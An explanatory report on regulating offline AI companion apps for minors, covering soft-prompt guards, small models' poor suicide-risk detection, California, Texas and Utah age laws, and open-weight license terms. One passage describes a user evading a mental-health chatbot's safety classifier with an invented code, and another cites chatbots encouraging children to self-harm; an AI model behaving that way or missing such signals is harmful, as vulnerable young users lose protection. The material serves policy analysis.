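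Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm tried to get the benefit of a guard without running one. They used soft prompts, short sequences of learned numbers that the app places before the user's message. During training, the guard classifies the chat model's replies as safe or unsafe, and the soft prompt is adjusted so that the model keeps its safe replies and gives the refusal in place of unsafe ones. The training minimizes the total variation distance D between the guarded system and the chat model with the soft prompt. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of replies. On any test that scores replies between −1 and 1, their average scores differ by at most 2D.

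The researchers tried this on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits. The soft prompts added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, and recovered much of the guard's protection against a standard set of harmful requests. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the guard, so it may miss the same things the guard misses. Protecting against harmful requests is also a different problem from stopping a chatbot from telling a child it loves them.

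Whether a companion app should use soft prompts or a separate guard depends on whether users can change the model. Soft prompts only work with the model they were trained with. A separate guard uses more resources, but it can check the replies of any model the user loads. An app could also run the guard once on each new character description. This would take much less compute than checking every reply and would catch a character whose scenario includes the word "girlfriend", but it would miss a romance that develops during the chat.

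### Recognizing a crisis on the phone

Both California laws require a referral to a crisis service. SB 243 requires one when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so the app has to recognize them. When there is a credible and imminent threat, SB 1119 also requires the operator to alert a linked parent or let the child connect directly to 988, the US crisis line. SB 1119 expressly allows that connection through the child's own device. A permanent button that dials 988 needs a phone network, but it doesn't need the developer's server or any detection of suicidal thoughts. The button probably doesn't satisfy SB 243 by itself, because that law ties the referral to what the user says.

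Having a server hasn't made companion companies good at giving crisis referrals. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that companion apps gave one in 5.4% of test conversations about suicidal thoughts, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. Most of that gap must come from how companies design and train the products.

Small models have a weaker record at judging suicide risk than at judging mood. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Menta*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to classify Reddit posts and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in about 3 GB of memory. It was right about stress 82% of the time and about depression 80% of the time, as good as two models roughly three times its size. For suicide the results were much worse:

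| Task | Menta | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or depression without them | 0.60 | 0.68 and 0.72 |
| Any sign of suicide risk, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.73 and 0.87 |
| Five levels of suicide risk | 0.35 | 0.40 and 0.48 |

The yes-or-no score is worse than it looks. About 78% of the people in that dataset showed some sign of risk, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.78. Zhang and colleagues trained Menta to do equally well on common and rare categories, which can lower plain accuracy, but the result is still too weak to rely on in an app for teenagers. *Beyond Scale* (2025) argues small models understand mental-health text about as well as GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Menta's results suggest this depends heavily on the task.

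Specialized training seems to matter more than size alone. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports on a filter from Verily, a health technology company. On Verily's own test set, the filter caught 94.4% of the texts about suicide and correctly passed 99.0% of the others. OpenAI's general moderation filter caught 67.5% and correctly passed 82.5%. The published scores don't show whether Verily's filter would fit on a phone beside a chat model.

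Even a filter that good raises many false alarms, because crises are rare. If a share p of conversations involves a crisis, the probability that an alarm is correct is

sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where sensitivity is the share of crises the filter catches and specificity is the share of other conversations it lets pass. With p at 1%, Verily's figures give 49%, so about half the alarms would be false. OpenAI's filter would be right about one time in 27. The true share may be lower than 1%. OpenAI disclosed in 2025, according to PYMNTS, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate only one in eight of the Verily filter's alarms would be correct.

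A mistaken referral to a helpline does limited damage, though it can drive people away. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which studied people who turned to AI during a crisis, was frustrated that the chatbot kept recommending a helpline and went to sleep without calling. A mistaken message to a parent is more serious, and even a correct one can be dangerous if the parent is causing the distress. SB 1119 allows the message only where it doesn't risk serious harm to the child. A hosted service can ask a trained person to assess that risk, but an offline app has to rely on the model, which is a good reason to use the helpline connection instead.

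Hosted systems reduce false alarms with a second check. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a light classifier screens each message in the context of earlier turns, and a slower reasoning step then separates real danger from metaphors, exaggeration and memories of past events in the flagged messages. A phone could run both steps, and only flagged messages would be delayed further.

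An offline developer can't find out what the safety system missed. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a hosted mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. Clinicians found 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier hadn't flagged. In 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway, so the model's own training made up for most of the classifier's misses. One user invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm, and the classifier missed later messages written only in that code. Slingshot AI learned this because it stored the conversations and people read them.

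Young people's language is a further difficulty. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* used language models not adapted to how teenagers write on phones, and its researchers call that adaptation a key next step. They also saw only what participants typed, whereas a companion app has both sides of the conversation, which should make detection easier.

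### Reporting and the reason people run models locally

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many crisis referrals it issued. The report must not include personal information, and the office will publish the data. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" but doesn't define that term.

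The referral count is harmless, but a company usually needs sensitive records to produce it. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises operators to set up logging and recordkeeping so they can count referrals accurately. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that crisis duties may lead operators to monitor conversations, keep chat logs and draw conclusions about users' mental health, which could conflict with privacy law and with what users want. Such monitoring would most harm people who choose a local companion so that nobody else can read their chats.

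An offline app can avoid most of the conflict by keeping a count on the phone of the referrals it displays and sending the total once a year, without the conversation or a name. Layla's maker would still have to change its promise that no information leaves the device. The server would also receive the phone's internet address, and in an app with a few dozen users, a total of one could point to a particular person.

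Randomized response, an old survey technique, offers stronger protection. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it truthfully reports whether it displayed a referral, and on tails it answers yes or no at random, so no single answer reveals much about the phone's owner. If a share f of phones displayed a referral, the expected share of yes answers is y = f/2 + 1/4, so the developer can estimate f as 2y − 1/2. With n phones, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.87/√n. If f were 0.15%, the standard error would exceed f until about 330,000 phones had answered. Over a full year f would be higher and fewer phones would be needed, but for most offline apps the noise would still hide the result. The method also estimates the share of phones that displayed a referral, while SB 243 calls for the number of referrals.

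A developer might argue that the phone, not the operator, issued the referrals, and report zero. That would keep every chat private but give the state a misleading statistic.

SB 1119's rule on preserving records is harder to reconcile with privacy. After an operator gives notice of an imminent threat, it must keep any record of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. An operator that never held the conversation can argue that it has no record to preserve, and the law doesn't require it to create one. If a court disagreed, the app could upload the chat, which would give a company some of the most private messages a child is likely to write. The app could instead lock the chat on the phone, but the child could still remove it by deleting the app, and anyone who knows the phone's passcode might read it.

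### The duties in the three cases

Layla's maker, the seller in case 1, can do nearly everything in the top two-thirds of the table. It controls the app's interface, chooses the model that downloads at first launch, and can test the two together before release. It would need a small online component for the yearly count. Its main difficulty is that users can load another model, which would remove any protection in the original one. A separate guard would keep working after the change. The maker could also remove the option to load another model, but some customers presumably bought the app for that feature.

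In case 2, the runner app with an imported model, some duties depend on the app and others on the model. PocketPal AI's developer could add a notice, a timer and a helpline button that work with every model on Hugging Face, but can't assess all of those models in advance, let alone every character that users write for them. The developer could restrict minors to a short list of tested models, but that would bring the app close to case 1 and require knowing which users are minors.

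A teenager who installs software from outside the store, as in case 3, can remove any of these features, because someone who can build PocketPal AI from its public code can first delete a timer or a notice. An app's defaults may still matter, because many people who build software from a tutorial won't change anything. A time limit set in the phone's operating system is harder to avoid, because the operating system tracks the time.

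### Treating every user as a child

SB 1119 lets an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages apply the children's protections to everyone instead (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An offline app without accounts can do this without learning anything about its users.

The alternative may also spare the operator some of the hardest duties. The provision lists only the safeguards built into the product and the limits on advertising and data, not the risk assessment, the audits or the preserved records. Elsewhere, the law applies those three to an operator that allows children "once age has been determined". An operator using the alternative never determines age, so on a literal reading those duties don't apply to it. A prosecutor would answer that an operator that admits everyone is clearly allowing children, and that the legislature can't have meant to exempt the companies that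 know least about their users. The prosecutor's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the wording gives a small developer a real argument.

Applying the children's rules to everyone would restrict adults too. Under those rules, the companion forgets each conversation, stops after an hour, and allows two hours of use a day. It can't express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the user, or encourage the user to rely on it for emotional support. For users aged 16 and over, saved chats that the user can choose to reopen don't legally count as memory, as long as the operator doesn't build a lasting profile from them. An operator that doesn't know its users' ages can't safely assume they are at least 16, so it might have to stop them from reopening even yesterday's chat.

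Once an operator has "actual knowledge" that a user isn't a child, the law lets it change the defaults on memory, notifications and time, but not lift the ban on romance. An offline developer could get that knowledge from the phone's age signal, but then it could have used the signal to determine age in the first place. It is unclear whether an operator could apply the ordinary rules to confirmed adults and the children's rules to everyone else, because the law requires only that it do one or the other.

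These restrictions might be tolerable for PocketPal AI as a general assistant, although a two-hour limit would annoy someone who uses it for work. But the restrictions would remove most of what Layla sells. An adult or a 15-year-old who wants a romantic partner with a memory would have a reason to leave a compliant app for a runner app or a modified copy without the restrictions.

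## Age signals from the phone and the app store

The phone that runs an offline companion app often stores its user's age, even though the app itself may have no information about the user. Apple and Google collect a birth date when someone opens an account, and parents who set up a child's phone usually enter the child's. From January 1, 2027, California will require operating systems to send apps the user's age bracket and developers to request it. Texas instead requires app stores to check ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah will do the same from May 2027. All of these laws regulate apps, and they are hard to apply to local companions mostly because a model file isn't an app.

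### How California's signal works

The legislature passed the Digital Age Assurance Act in 2025 as AB 1043 and revised it with AB 1856, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119. The Act doesn't require anyone to prove their age. In the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the process goes like this:

1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system requires the account holder to enter the age or birth date of the device's primary user. The account holder has to be an adult, or the parent or guardian of a user under 18.
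2. The operating system turns the age into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The app store requests the bracket from the operating system.
4. The app's developer requests it from the operating system or the store when the user downloads and launches the app.
5. From then on, the law treats the developer as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

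The requirements are weaker for devices set up before 2027. The operating system must offer a way to enter an age on them by July 1, 2027, but nobody has to use it. A phone that a 15-year-old already owns might never send a signal unless a parent goes into the settings. Developers must request a signal for apps already on a device by the same date, but only if they have updated those apps since the start of 2026.

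The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Families can't sue under the Act. Developers, stores and operating systems that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal.

The Act doesn't prohibit children from doing anything. An earlier version would have required a parent's consent before certain users could download apps, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043* (2025), but the final law does not. The signal matters because other laws impose duties on companies that know a user is a minor. If PocketPal AI's developer counts as an operator under SB 1119, a signal of "13 to 15" triggers the rules for children. If not, the companion law doesn't require the developer to change the app, even though the developer now knows the user is a young teenager.

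### Which parts of a local companion the Act covers

Layla and PocketPal AI are both distributed through app stores, so their developers will have to request the signal. The Act has no exception for free, small or offline apps.

The Act doesn't seem to cover the model itself. Its definition of an application excludes software components that aren't offered to consumers as stand-alone programs through a covered store. A weight file needs a runner app to work, so it seems to be a component at most, and a character description is only text. A teenager can use PocketPal AI's built-in search to download an uncensored model without triggering a new request for the user's age.

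Hugging Face probably isn't a covered store either. The Act defines one as a site or service that distributes other people's applications, and a model repository mostly distributes models. The Act also excludes platforms for add-ons that run only inside another program, which fits PocketPal AI's character marketplace. But each llamafile is a program that runs by itself, and Mozilla distributes llamafiles through Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could call the site a store at least for those files. Hugging Face would then have to request a signal from each visitor's operating system, and websites have no established way to do that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), a staff analysis from April, describes a plan to have browsers relay the signal to websites, but legislators later dropped that plan.

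A repository may not be allowed to use the signal voluntarily, because the Act forbids anyone to request it unless the Act or another law requires them to. This stops a website from collecting ages for its own purposes, but it may also stop Hugging Face from using the signal to keep minors away from uncensored models. If SB 1119 made Hugging Face an operator, the site could argue that SB 1119 required the request. That argument is doubtful, since SB 1119 lets an operator apply the children's protections to everyone instead of determining ages. A repository is also unlikely to claim operator status just to get the signal.

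A teenager who installs software from outside the store, for example by following Arm's tutorial, gets an app that no covered store distributed. The phone still has the user's age, but nobody has a duty to request it. A hobbyist who offers only their own app on their own website also seems to have no such duty, because the Act defines a developer as someone with an application in a covered store. GitHub, where many open-source projects post installable files, looks much more like a covered store. But anyone who builds PocketPal AI from its public code can delete the lines that request the signal.

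### The open-source exemption

Under AB 1856, the term "operating system provider" no longer includes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Makers of open-source systems such as Linux had complained that they couldn't comply. EFF (2026) told the Assembly in May that most of these systems have no central accounts, so they have no point at which to ask for a user's age, and that one project had already blocked all its California users.

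The exemption does little for PocketPal AI, despite the app's permissive license, because its developer was never an operating system provider and the definition of a developer contains no similar exemption. After the Assembly added the wording, the EFF said lawmakers should clarify that it covers open-source applications as well as operating systems, but they didn't. Alajaji (2026), withdrawing the EFF's opposition in July, referred to an "exemption for open-source developers", but an app maker who relied on that description would be taking a risk.

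The wording may also exempt more companies than legislators intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it exempts a person or entity, not a product. Microsoft publishes a set of Windows utilities under an open license, and Google oversees the open-source version of Android, so each could claim it is no longer an operating system provider. If a court agreed, Android phones wouldn't have to send a signal, and a developer's duty to request one would have little effect there. A court would more likely limit the exemption to the open-source product, since nothing suggests the legislature meant to exempt the two largest suppliers of operating systems. No court or Attorney General had interpreted the wording when Novaknown wrote.

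### What the signal changes for an offline app

Until now, the developer of an offline app without accounts could usually say it didn't know a user was a minor. In California, a developer whose app is in an app store loses that defense when the user's phone sends an age signal. The signal suits offline software because the operating system can pass the user's age bracket to the app without an identity document or a server.

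A developer might still claim not to know a user's age, because the Act defines a signal as data sent "to an application" but attributes knowledge to a "developer that receives" it. Suppose Layla reads the user's age bracket, switches off romance, and never sends the bracket anywhere. The company behind Layla then knows nothing about that user and could argue that only the app received the signal. This argument looks weak, because the Act orders developers to request the signal, and an offline developer can do so only through its app. Accepting it would also let any developer escape the Act by leaving the signal on the phone.

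The signal also weakens the argument that a small operator can avoid SB 1119's audits and risk assessments by treating every user as a child. That argument depends on the operator never determining anyone's age. The Digital Age Assurance Act requires developers to treat the signal as the primary indicator "for purposes of determining the user's age", so a developer that has received it can hardly claim that it never determined the user's age. The argument still applies mainly to software from outside the covered stores and to phones that send no signal.

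In return, the developer can stop treating everyone as a child. If the age signal shows that a user is 16 or 17, the app can let them reopen saved chats, which SB 1119 doesn't count as memory at that age. If it shows that the user is an adult, the app can offer a romantic partner with a long memory. Using the signal is probably the best available way for Layla's maker to comply with SB 1119 and still sell its product to adults without adding accounts.

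An age limit based on this signal works only if the signal is right, and the developer of an offline app is badly placed to notice when it is wrong. The Act requires developers to use their own "clear and convincing" information when it contradicts the signal. A hosted service might have such information, for example from a parent's account settings. Conversations in an offline app stay on the phone, so a user could mention being in ninth grade without the developer learning of it.

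### Typed-in ages and shared devices

The Act doesn't require anyone to check that the person setting up the device is an adult or a parent. A 15-year-old who sets up their own phone can enter a birth date in 1990, and every app will then receive "18 and over". The Assembly committee's staff wrote that a minor willing to lie can easily do so on websites that already ask for a birth date. The Act relies on the same kind of question but moves it to device setup, when a parent is more likely to be present. That should help most with younger children, whose parents usually set up their devices, and less with teenagers who buy a used phone or reset an old one.

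Legislators had reasons not to demand proof of age. According to the staff analysis, document checks would require people to send identity papers to potentially dozens of platforms, and many adolescents have no suitable papers. Methods that estimate age from a face or from behavior need a lot of data and are least reliable near the age cutoffs. Local companions add another reason, since a hobbyist who gives away an offline app should not be storing copies of teenagers' passports.

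The signal describes the device's primary user, who may not be the person holding it. If a 15-year-old borrows a parent's tablet, the app receives "18 and over". The Act doesn't impose liability for what happens when someone else uses a shared device. In its letter to the Assembly, the EFF objected that this system is hardest on low-income households, where people of different ages often share one device. An adult who takes over a child's old phone may also be treated as a minor, so that the companion refuses to flirt.

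### Apple's and Google's interfaces

Apple and Google built ways to pass users' ages to apps before California's law took effect, and the differences between the two systems matter for local software.

Apple's developer documentation describes Declared Age Range, an interface introduced with iOS 26 in 2025. The app supplies up to three boundary ages, such as 13, 16 and 18, and receives an age range instead of a birth date, along with whether the user or a guardian declared the age. The user, or a parent who manages a child's account, can choose to always share the range, decide each time, or never share it. California's Act seems not to allow refusal, because it requires the operating system to give an age signal to any developer that must request one.

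Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, comes from the Play Store app rather than from Android itself. It returns an age range and the account's status, such as a verified adult or a minor whose parent supervises the account. According to Google's documentation, the service is available only where the law requires it and returns an error for apps that Google Play didn't install. So an Android companion app downloaded from a website couldn't get a user's age range this way, even if its developer wanted to comply.

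### The store as gatekeeper in Texas and Utah

Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025. Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have since passed similar laws (Folks, *Utah First State to Amend Its App Store Accountability Act*). Colorado and Illinois later took an approach closer to California's, in which the device supplies an age that someone has declared.

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* requires a store to verify a user's age category when the user creates an account. A minor's account must be linked to the verified account of a parent or guardian, who must approve every download and purchase separately. The store passes the age category and consent status to the app's developer, who has to use them. Violations can cost a store up to $10,000 each. As written, the law requires verification when someone creates an account, so a teenager who already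 had one may never be checked.

This is a real barrier for packaged companions. A Texan 15-year-old with a new account can't buy Layla unless a parent agrees. But the consent screen is designed around data collection, so a private companion could look like one of the safest apps in the store. The screen may show the app's age rating, the content behind the rating, and the personal data the app collects. The developer assigns the rating, and Apple's store lists Layla as 4+. The developer of an offline app can also truthfully report that it collects almost no personal data.

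A parent approves a runner app once, as a general-purpose tool, and is never asked about the models downloaded inside it. Downloading a free model in PocketPal AI isn't a purchase, and the model probably isn't a "software application", although the Texas law doesn't define that term. If a court decided that a model was a software application, Hugging Face could count as an app store whenever someone downloaded one to a phone, and could have to check ages and ask parents about each file.

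The Texas law may apply to software from outside the usual stores. Barclay Damon's *Could Your Website Be an "App Store"* (2026), a law firm's alert, concludes that a website risks being an app store under that law if it hosts an Android installation file and gives it directly to users. The risk is greater if the site offers several apps. A site that only links to Google Play has a stronger argument that it isn't covered. No court has decided the question, and the firm says the law doesn't clearly settle whether it applies to a site that offers only its own software. It's therefore unclear whether the law covers a hobbyist who offers a single companion app on a personal website, whom California's Act seems to miss. The Texas law doesn't cover a teenager who compiles the app at home, and it doesn't cover laptops because it concerns only mobile devices.

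The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) has since postponed the law's main duties to May 6, 2027, extended them to existing accounts within a year and to most pre-installed apps, and let developers have the store block minors from downloading their apps. Layla's maker could use this to sell only to adults. The Motion Picture Association wanted something similar in California, but the Assembly committee's staff objected that any developer who disliked the compliance work could then shut minors out. Utah also narrowed the range of app changes that require a parent to consent again. Adding a romance mode wouldn't require new consent unless the update changed the app's rating, content description, data collection or how it makes money.

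The amendments left the law with little enforcement. *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* explains that they removed the Utah Attorney General's authority to enforce it, so the law now depends on lawsuits by minors and their parents, who can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They can sue only over certain prohibited acts, which include misrepresenting the information on the consent screen and enforcing terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent, but not simply failing to verify an age.

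### The speech objection and the Texas litigation

Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked Texas's law on December 23, 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), he held that it likely violated the First Amendment. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before letting a teenager in. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, partly because the law exempts some apps based on their content, such as those for emergency services and college admission tests. The law failed the test because it restricted far more than Texas had a compelling reason to, including news, fitness and therapy apps.

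On June 4, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel let the law take effect during the appeal in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The panel reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. It concluded that the law faces at most a more lenient test, which requires only a reasonable fit between Texas's goal and its method. The panel also cited a brief describing children whom chatbots had encouraged to harm themselves, often in apps that stores presented as suitable for young teenagers.

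On July 6 the Supreme Court issued one-sentence orders declining to block the law, according to AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification*. The orders give no reasons, so they don't indicate how the Court would rule on the law itself. The Fifth Circuit heard the full appeal on August 4. Swift's *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (2026) reported that the judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and that they seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. They don't appear to have ruled since. In October the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear a dispute over a different Texas law on minors online, and its *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) threw out the earlier panel opinion. The decision after rehearing could change how these judges treat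 age checks in general.

The panel's reasoning fits offline software poorly. PocketPal AI is free and its chats can stay on the phone, so its users may give the developer neither money nor data. The developer of such an app would have a better argument than Apple or Google that Texas is restricting speech rather than commerce. That developer would probably have to bring its own case, because the panel was skeptical of striking down the whole law over some unusual situations. Layla's developer couldn't make the same argument, because Layla is a paid app.

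California's Act is easier to defend because it doesn't block any download, require a parent's consent, or make anyone prove their age. The EFF still considers it unconstitutional. It argues that minors have their own speech rights, and that the threat of penalties will push operating systems and app stores to demand identity documents even though the Act doesn't. That prediction seems too strong for this law, which excuses companies for wrong signals if they made a good-faith effort and doesn't require any personal information beyond what the signal needs. The prediction is more plausible for companion apps, if laws like the GUARD Act start to require a verified age rather than a typed-in one.

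The signal also seems to pose little privacy risk for a local companion. An app that receives "18 and over" and never goes online can't leak it. Someone still has to give an age to Apple, Google or Microsoft, but most account holders have already done so, and an adult who wants to stay anonymous can enter any adult birth date. The Texas system collects much more, because the store has to verify the ages of a teenager and an adult, and confirm that the adult is the teenager's parent, before the teenager can install even an offline app that keeps no records.

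### Controls that parents and devices can apply

Parents can already use Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link to approve downloads, block individual apps and set daily limits. Family Link can also keep a child from turning on Android's developer options, which Arm's tutorial requires. None of these tools detects what an app is doing, so their value depends on how much the parent knows.

Phones can also inspect some content themselves. Apple's Communication Safety feature detects nudity in pictures and videos on a child's phone, blurs it and shows a warning, without sending the images to Apple. Developers can build the same detector into other apps. The detector doesn't read text, which makes up most of a companion relationship. To detect simulated romance, an operating system would have to read the screen or keyboard input in every app, including private messages to friends. It would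 also need to run something like a guard model in the background, which is slow even on a fast phone.

A more drastic proposal is to let devices run only approved models. An approving body would cryptographically sign each model file, and the device would refuse to load a file whose signature is missing or doesn't match, much as iPhones already do with programs. Policy researchers have proposed related controls for AI chips, mostly in data centers, where there are fewer chips and the owners are companies.

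Approving model files by signature has a basic weakness on a phone. The operating system can recognize a program because it has to launch it, but it treats a weight file as data that a program reads. A runner app can load the weights and do the arithmetic itself, so the check works only if every runner app cooperates or the store removes those that don't. Any change to the file also breaks the signature, so every repackaged copy and harmless fine-tune would need its own approval. Someone would also have to decide which models to approve. Apple would be judging competitors to its own model, and a government would face a far stronger free-speech objection than the one against asking for a typed-in birth date.

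| Control | Packaged app, such as Layla | Runner app with an imported model | Software from outside the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent approves downloads | Works if the parent recognizes a companion | Parent approves the app but not the models | No effect, unless the parent also blocks outside installation |
| Filter by age rating | Lets Layla through at 4+ | The rating can't reflect the imported model | There may be no rating |
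| Block an app by name | Works | Works, for every model in that app | Works on the phone if the parent finds the app |
| Daily limit in the operating system | Works | Works, but also limits other uses of the app | Works on a phone the parent manages |
| Nudity detection | Only if the developer builds it in, and only for images | The same | The same, and the user can remove it |
| Approved models only | Works if the store requires it | Blocks most imported models if the app cooperates | The user can build an app without the check |

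## License conditions on model weights

A developer that publishes weights can't control what people do with the file, but it can attach a license that sets conditions on its use. The license could, for example, forbid using the model to simulate romance with a child. No model family that people commonly run on their own devices is licensed with that condition. The closest was a ban on sexually explicit content in the terms of Google's older Gemma models, and Gemma 4's license has no such ban.

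### Which models come with use conditions

Most developers either use a permissive license or write their own license and add an acceptable use policy. A permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model as long as they keep the license text and notices with it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines an acceptable use policy as a developer's policy on how people can and can't use its model.

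| Model family | License | Use policy | Conditions on minors, sex or companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Part of the license | Child exploitation, legally required age checks, sexual solicitation |
| Gemma 3 and earlier (Google) | Google's own | Yes | Sexually explicit content |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | None in the license | None |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, sometimes MIT | Separate, and the license doesn't mention it | None in the license |
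| Mistral's small models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | None in the license | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Separate and very short | Only a general duty to obey the law |

Meta's terms are the strictest in the table. Its Llama 4 license makes the use policy part of the agreement, but even the smallest Llama 4 model, with about 109 billion parameters, is too large to run on a phone. The license for Llama 3.2, which has 1 and 3 billion parameter versions that a phone can run, includes the same condition.

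Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits exploiting or harming children, illegally distributing material to minors, and failing to use "legally required age-gating" for such material. The age-gating clause adds little to existing law, because a company that sells a Llama companion breaches it only if a statute already requires an age check. The policy also bans sexual solicitation, but lists it among illegal activities, so Meta probably didn't mean the ban to cover an adult's erotic roleplay.

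Other clauses in Llama's policy could affect companions more. Users may not present Llama's output as written by a human, and a character that insists it is a real person arguably breaks that rule. Users also may not remove safety measures, so anyone who publishes an uncensored Llama model breaks the policy.

Google's older terms were stricter about sexual content. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, quotes their restriction on sexually explicit content, which covers content made for sexual gratification. Erotic roleplay with Gemma 3 therefore breaches its terms whatever the user's age, while a non-sexual girlfriend character does not. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the move to Apache 2.0 as a benefit to developers, who get "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Gemma 3 keeps its old terms,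 so two Gemma models on the same phone can have different rules.

Mistral released its best-known small chat models under Apache 2.0 and some larger ones under a non-commercial research license. Its search model, Clipstral, is also under Apache 2.0, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page in December 2026.

OpenAI and Alibaba combine a permissive license with a separate use policy. An OpenAI help page describes the Apache license for gpt-oss as "subject to" the company's usage policy. This combination may not work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for use restrictions, because it grants broad rights to use the work and already lists all the conditions for redistributing it. Alibaba's policy is even weaker, because a Qwen model's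 page and license don't mention it.

Chae and colleagues also examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 307 had permissive licenses and only 106 referred to a use policy. Counting the 96 Qwen models would nearly double the 106, but the researchers left them out because neither the models' licenses nor their pages mention the policy.

A developer that wants to call its license open source can't add an age limit. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists point by point, rules out discrimination against groups of people and fields of endeavor, so a license that excluded minors or companion apps would not qualify. Meta already uses terms that don't meet this definition, since its policy withholds Llama 4's multimodal models from people who live in the EU. Meta could exclude companions for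 minors in the same way.

### How a condition passes to the next user

Licenses with use conditions require each person who shares the model to pass the conditions on. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), anyone who redistributes the model or a derivative of it must include a copy of the agreement, keep a notice file and display the words "Built with Llama". The name of a new model trained from Llama must begin with "Llama". Under the license, using the model counts as agreeing to the terms, even if the user never clicked on anything.

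Some developers who modify a model comply with its license conditions. For example, Bode, a fine-tune of Llama 2, has a *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* that repeats Meta's prohibitions and attributes them to Meta.

A license condition can get lost. Suppose a laboratory publishes Heron, a model with 4 billion parameters, under a license that forbids using it to simulate romance with anyone under 18 and requires everyone who shares the model to pass that rule on.

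1. The laboratory posts Heron on a repository and makes visitors click "I accept" before they can download it.
2. A modifier clicks, downloads Heron, trains it further on romantic dialogue, and uploads the result as Heron Sweetheart. The modifier labels it "Apache 2.0", perhaps out of carelessness, and doesn't include Heron's license.
3. A repackager who has never visited the laboratory's page compresses Heron Sweetheart to 4 bits and uploads it from another account, copying the Apache label.
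4. A 15-year-old finds the compressed file through PocketPal AI's search and downloads it without seeing any license.

The modifier broke Heron's license, but the repackager and the teenager could obey every term they had seen and still do what the laboratory prohibited. Even if the modifier had been more careful, the repackager could have uploaded the model file without the license. The teenager might not see the license even if it survived every step. The GGUF format has a license field, so a runner app could show the license before loading a model, but nothing obliges the app's developer to do that.

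A modified model can also be subject to more than one set of license terms. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one, under the MIT license. Chae and colleagues point out that these models also remain subject to the license of whichever model DeepSeek started from, which someone who reads only the MIT label would miss.

### How often licenses change or disappear

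Large studies of model repositories suggest that breaks like Heron's are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licenses of modified models with those of the models they came from. It found 162 types of license, which could be ordered so that 84% of the license changes from parent to copy ran in the same direction, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The paper uses the old Gemma terms as an example. Those terms required that every recipient be given a copy of them, but this evidently didn't prevent the drift.

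The lowest compliance figure comes from *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), which traced licenses from datasets to models to software projects. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning license, which restricts particular uses, kept its obligations. Permissive licenses carried over at the same step in 91.9% of cases. The 0.4% figure probably overstates noncompliance among companions, because a project's license on GitHub normally covers only the project's own code. A program that merely fetches Llama when it starts may not be redistributing the weights.

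Missing license text is a separate problem from a changed label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that only 4.2% included the complete license text and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Software developers were far more consistent, including the text with 91.9% of 16,408 applications. Omitting the text of an Apache license does little harm to children, but omitting the text of a Llama license would separate the model from its use policy.

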